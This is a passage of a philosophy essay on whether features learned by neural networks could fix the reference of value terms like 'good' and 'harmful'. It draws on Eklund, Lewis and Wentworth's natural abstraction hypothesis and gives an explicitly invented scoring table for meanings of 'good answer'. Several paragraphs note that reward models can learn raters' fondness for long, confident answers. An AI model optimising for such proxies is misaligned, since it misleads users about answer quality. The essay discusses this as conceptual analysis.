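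We can say that our concept is the right one to use, but the Others can say with equal truth that theirs is "right" in their sense. In *Choosing Normative Concepts*, a review of Eklund's book of that name, McPherson calls this symmetry alarming because each side can answer every criticism from the other in its own terms.

Eklund argues that believers in naturalness would change the subject if they tried to break the symmetry by finding out whose concept picks out the more natural property. Even if metaphysicians proved that the Others' property is more natural, it wouldn't follow that we should act as they do, because a property can be more fundamental and still matter less to how we should live. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026), in discussing the philosopher Timothy Williamson, similarly grants that one community's moral words may well pick out more natural properties than another's,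 but argues that the underlying problem is about action, not truth or reference.

Eklund is more hopeful about denying that conflicting alternatives are possible. If a concept's role in guiding action fixes its referent, as it does on Williams's account, then the Others' word refers to the same property as ours. Eklund sees two difficulties. Other communities could have concepts with slightly different roles, each with its own referent, and the same problem would arise for those. The role might also fix the referent for an irrelevant reason. For example, a capricious god could decree that all concepts with the same role apply to the same acts, but that would not show that the acts were worth choosing.

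In *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, McPherson (2018) argues that fixing reference by role does nothing to establish Eklund's ambitious realism, on which reality itself favours some ways of acting. Eklund replies that fixing reference by role was only meant to be necessary for this realism, not sufficient. On both positions, even if researchers proved that a feature in a language model perfectly matched the referent of "harmful", developers would still have to decide whether the model should act on that feature.

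### A magnet, a record of use or an instrument

A learned feature could contribute to the reference of a value term in three different ways, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

A learned feature could be a reference magnet, meaning that the property it represents becomes the referent partly because networks find that property simple. This is the most ambitious role, but people called things good long before anyone built a neural network, so the biases of a network trained this year can't be part of what gave the word its referent. If networks and speakers find the same property simple, its simplicity for speakers is what helps fix the referent, as it would on any plausible version of parochial eligibility. If the property is simple for networks because it is natural, its naturalness helps fix the referent, and its simplicity for networks is only a sign of that naturalness.

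Networks could have more influence on what words refer to in the future. A company might write a policy that defines "harmful" as whatever its classifier flags. However complicated the classifier's rule was, the company's word would then refer to what it flags, because people had chosen to use the word that way. A learned property can also become more important as more systems act on it. If every bank lent according to the same model's score, the score would help to explain who owned a house. That would be a good reason to have a word for the score, but it wouldn't show that "creditworthy" had meant the score all along.

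More modestly, a feature can serve as a record of how people use a term. Language models learn from far more examples of people praising, blaming and warning each other than any philosopher could read. If a feature predicts how speakers will apply "harmful" to new messages, it is evidence of their dispositions to use the word, which Lewis weighs against eligibility. For this, the training text has to come from the speakers whose use counts, and researchers have to test the feature on cases where the candidate meanings differ. They also have to distinguish what people mean from the mistakes they make, since reward models, for example, can learn raters' fondness for long answers. A record of use can't decide between meanings that fit use equally well, which is what philosophers introduced eligibility to do.

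The feature could also be an instrument. The height of the mercury in a thermometer is useful because it rises and falls with temperature. It needn't be an eligible property itself, since other facts make temperature the referent of "temperature". Similarly, a network might detect whether an answer benefits someone, while something else makes benefit the referent of "good". An instrument has to keep tracking its property when other conditions change, which the pneumonia network failed to do when the hospitals changed. Someone also has to check it against a separate source of information, which for benefit could mean following up with people who took the advice.

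Moral Twin Earth shows that a network can fill one of these last two roles well and the other poorly. Suppose engineers on Earth train a network on their community's 100 verdicts, and it reproduces all of them. It is then a perfect record of how people on Earth use "good". But if their word refers to the Kantian property, which fits only 80 of the verdicts, the network is wrong about 20 of the 100 acts. Further training on the same verdicts wouldn't make it a better detector of that property.

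### Three candidates for "good answer"

An example can illustrate what would happen if simplicity for a network did act as a magnet. Suppose people apply the phrase "good answer" to a chatbot's replies, and the phrase has three candidate meanings: the answer benefits the person who asked, raters approve of it, or it is long and confident. The speakers judge 100 familiar answers, such as recipes and explanations of homework. The helpful answers are also the ones that raters like, and they tend to be long and confident. Each candidate meaning fits 95 of the 100 verdicts.

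They also judge 40 unfamiliar answers after learning what happened to the people who received them. One answer is a flattering business plan that led to bankruptcy, and another is a blunt two-line warning that saved someone's eyesight. The table shows how many verdicts each candidate fits and how many bits it takes to describe the candidate in terms of what one network can compute. All the figures are invented.

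| "Good answer" means that it | Familiar verdicts, of 100 | Unfamiliar verdicts, of 40 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits the person | 95 | 38 | 50 |
| Wins raters' approval | 95 | 30 | 30 |
| Is long and confident | 95 | 10 | 10 |

A candidate's score is the number of verdicts it fits minus a weight *w* for every bit:

score = verdicts − *w* × bits

With only the familiar answers, the three candidates fit use equally well, so the one with the fewest bits is the referent if simplicity has any weight above zero. "Good answer" then means "long and confident answer". Breaking the tie between green and grue by eligibility picks out the property people meant, but the same method picks out a shortcut here.

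Including the unfamiliar answers separates the candidates, and the result then depends on the weight.

| Weight per bit | Benefits the person | Wins raters' approval | Is long and confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **133** | 125 | 105 |
| 0.2 | **123** | 119 | 103 |
| 0.6 | 103 | **107** | 99 |
| 1.2 | 73 | 89 | **93** |

The referent is benefit at weights below 0.4, approval between 0.4 and 1, and length and confidence above 1. The speakers and their dispositions are the same in every row, and at high weights the referent conflicts with what they say about bankruptcy and eyesight.

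More data would help only if it included enough unfamiliar cases, because all three candidates tie on use in familiar cases, however many there are. If the weight is 1, each unfamiliar verdict gives benefit an average advantage of 0.2 over approval (38/40 − 30/40). Benefit starts 20 bits behind, so it would take more than 100 unfamiliar verdicts to overtake approval. If only one answer in 1,000 is unfamiliar, that requires more than 100,000 answers.

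Lewis's own measure might not avoid the problem, because being long and confident probably also has a shorter physical definition than benefiting someone. Someone who trusts the speakers' verdicts on the unfamiliar cases can give simplicity a low weight, but then it has little effect except in ties. On Williams's approach, we would instead look at what people do after calling an answer good. If they follow its advice and recommend it to friends with the same problem, their conduct makes more sense if "good" refers to benefit than if it refers to length.

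### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The most hopeful view of learned features is that the properties that value terms refer to aren't hard for any capable learner to learn, because they stand out in the world itself. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, has developed this idea as the natural abstraction hypothesis, which holds that very different minds tend to arrive at the same high-level concepts.

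In Wentworth's version, a natural abstraction is a summary of the information about one part of the world that is relevant to parts far away. A litre of air contains more than 10²² molecules, each with its own position and velocity, but an engineer can work out how hard the air pushes on a piston from just its volume, temperature and amount. Random collisions wipe out almost all the other details before they can affect anything far away. The idea also covers kinds of distance other than distance in space. The trees of one species share most of their DNA sequence because they inherited it from common ancestors, so one tree's sequence gives information about trees on the other side of a continent.

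If this is right, learners with different goals should still converge, because whatever they care about at a distance depends on the same summaries. Wentworth also expects natural abstractions to be discrete, meaning that none has another arbitrarily close to it. This would explain how a child can learn "tree" from a few examples even though many properties fit those examples. It would also explain how people could refer to trees before anyone knew that wood was made of cells, since they had picked out the right summary without knowing everything in it.

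Such properties would make excellent reference magnets. They would be as eligible as trees and people, even if their physical definitions were very long, and networks would not find them by accident. The hypothesis would therefore provide the missing connection between what is simple for networks and what is natural, at least for networks trained on a wide enough range of tasks.

Value terms are a harder case. Wentworth distinguishes the things people value, such as trees, health and other people, from human values themselves, and is more confident that the things are natural abstractions than that the values are. To see why caution about values is reasonable, suppose one conception of a good life gives health a weight of 0.60 and freedom a weight of 0.40, and another gives them 0.59 and 0.41. Health and freedom might each be a natural abstraction, but the two conceptions are nearly identical,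 infinitely many others lie between them, and nothing outside human preferences makes one of them stand out.

Parts of morality might still qualify, because agents who have to cooperate may all need some notion of returning favours or dividing things fairly. Critics reply that the human sense of justice also depends on social instincts shaped by a long and partly accidental evolutionary history that other minds wouldn't share.

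They also doubt that natural abstractions are unique even for physical things. Traditional navigators in the Caroline Islands of Micronesia track a voyage by imagining how a third island moves against the stars. Some Western anthropologists took this island for an emergency refuge, although it is sometimes imaginary. Maps and reference islands both help sailors cross the same ocean, so both are useful abstractions, but someone who uses one may find the other baffling. Concepts can also change with people's purposes. American law once held that landowners owned the air above their land to an indefinite height, but aeroplanes led to a narrower idea of ownership.

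Wentworth allows that minds will pick different abstractions according to their needs, so islanders near the equator may never form a concept of snow. But Wentworth claims that two minds that do have the concept won't have slightly different versions of it. However, a mind with limited memory can't keep all the information that is relevant at a distance, and what it keeps will depend on what it cares about. Comparisons of trained networks fit this fairly well, since the representations in vision and language models match on broad groups of things and much less on the details.

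Another objection is that a learner that identifies people by their effects at a distance may count a perfect imitation with no experiences as a person. That would matter a great deal for "benefits the person", since such an imitation may have nothing to gain from an answer. Wentworth replies that inner structure can be relevant at a distance, as the DNA of trees is. This reply works well for things with a common ancestry, but less well for consciousness, which nobody knows how to detect from the outside.

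If Wentworth is right only about the things people value, learned features could still detect those things well, but people's use of "good" would have to determine how much each thing counts. A network that had already learned features for health, money and understanding might also need only 25 bits, rather than 50, to describe "benefits the person." Benefit would then beat approval at every weight once the unfamiliar cases were included, though "long and confident" would still win on the familiar cases alone.
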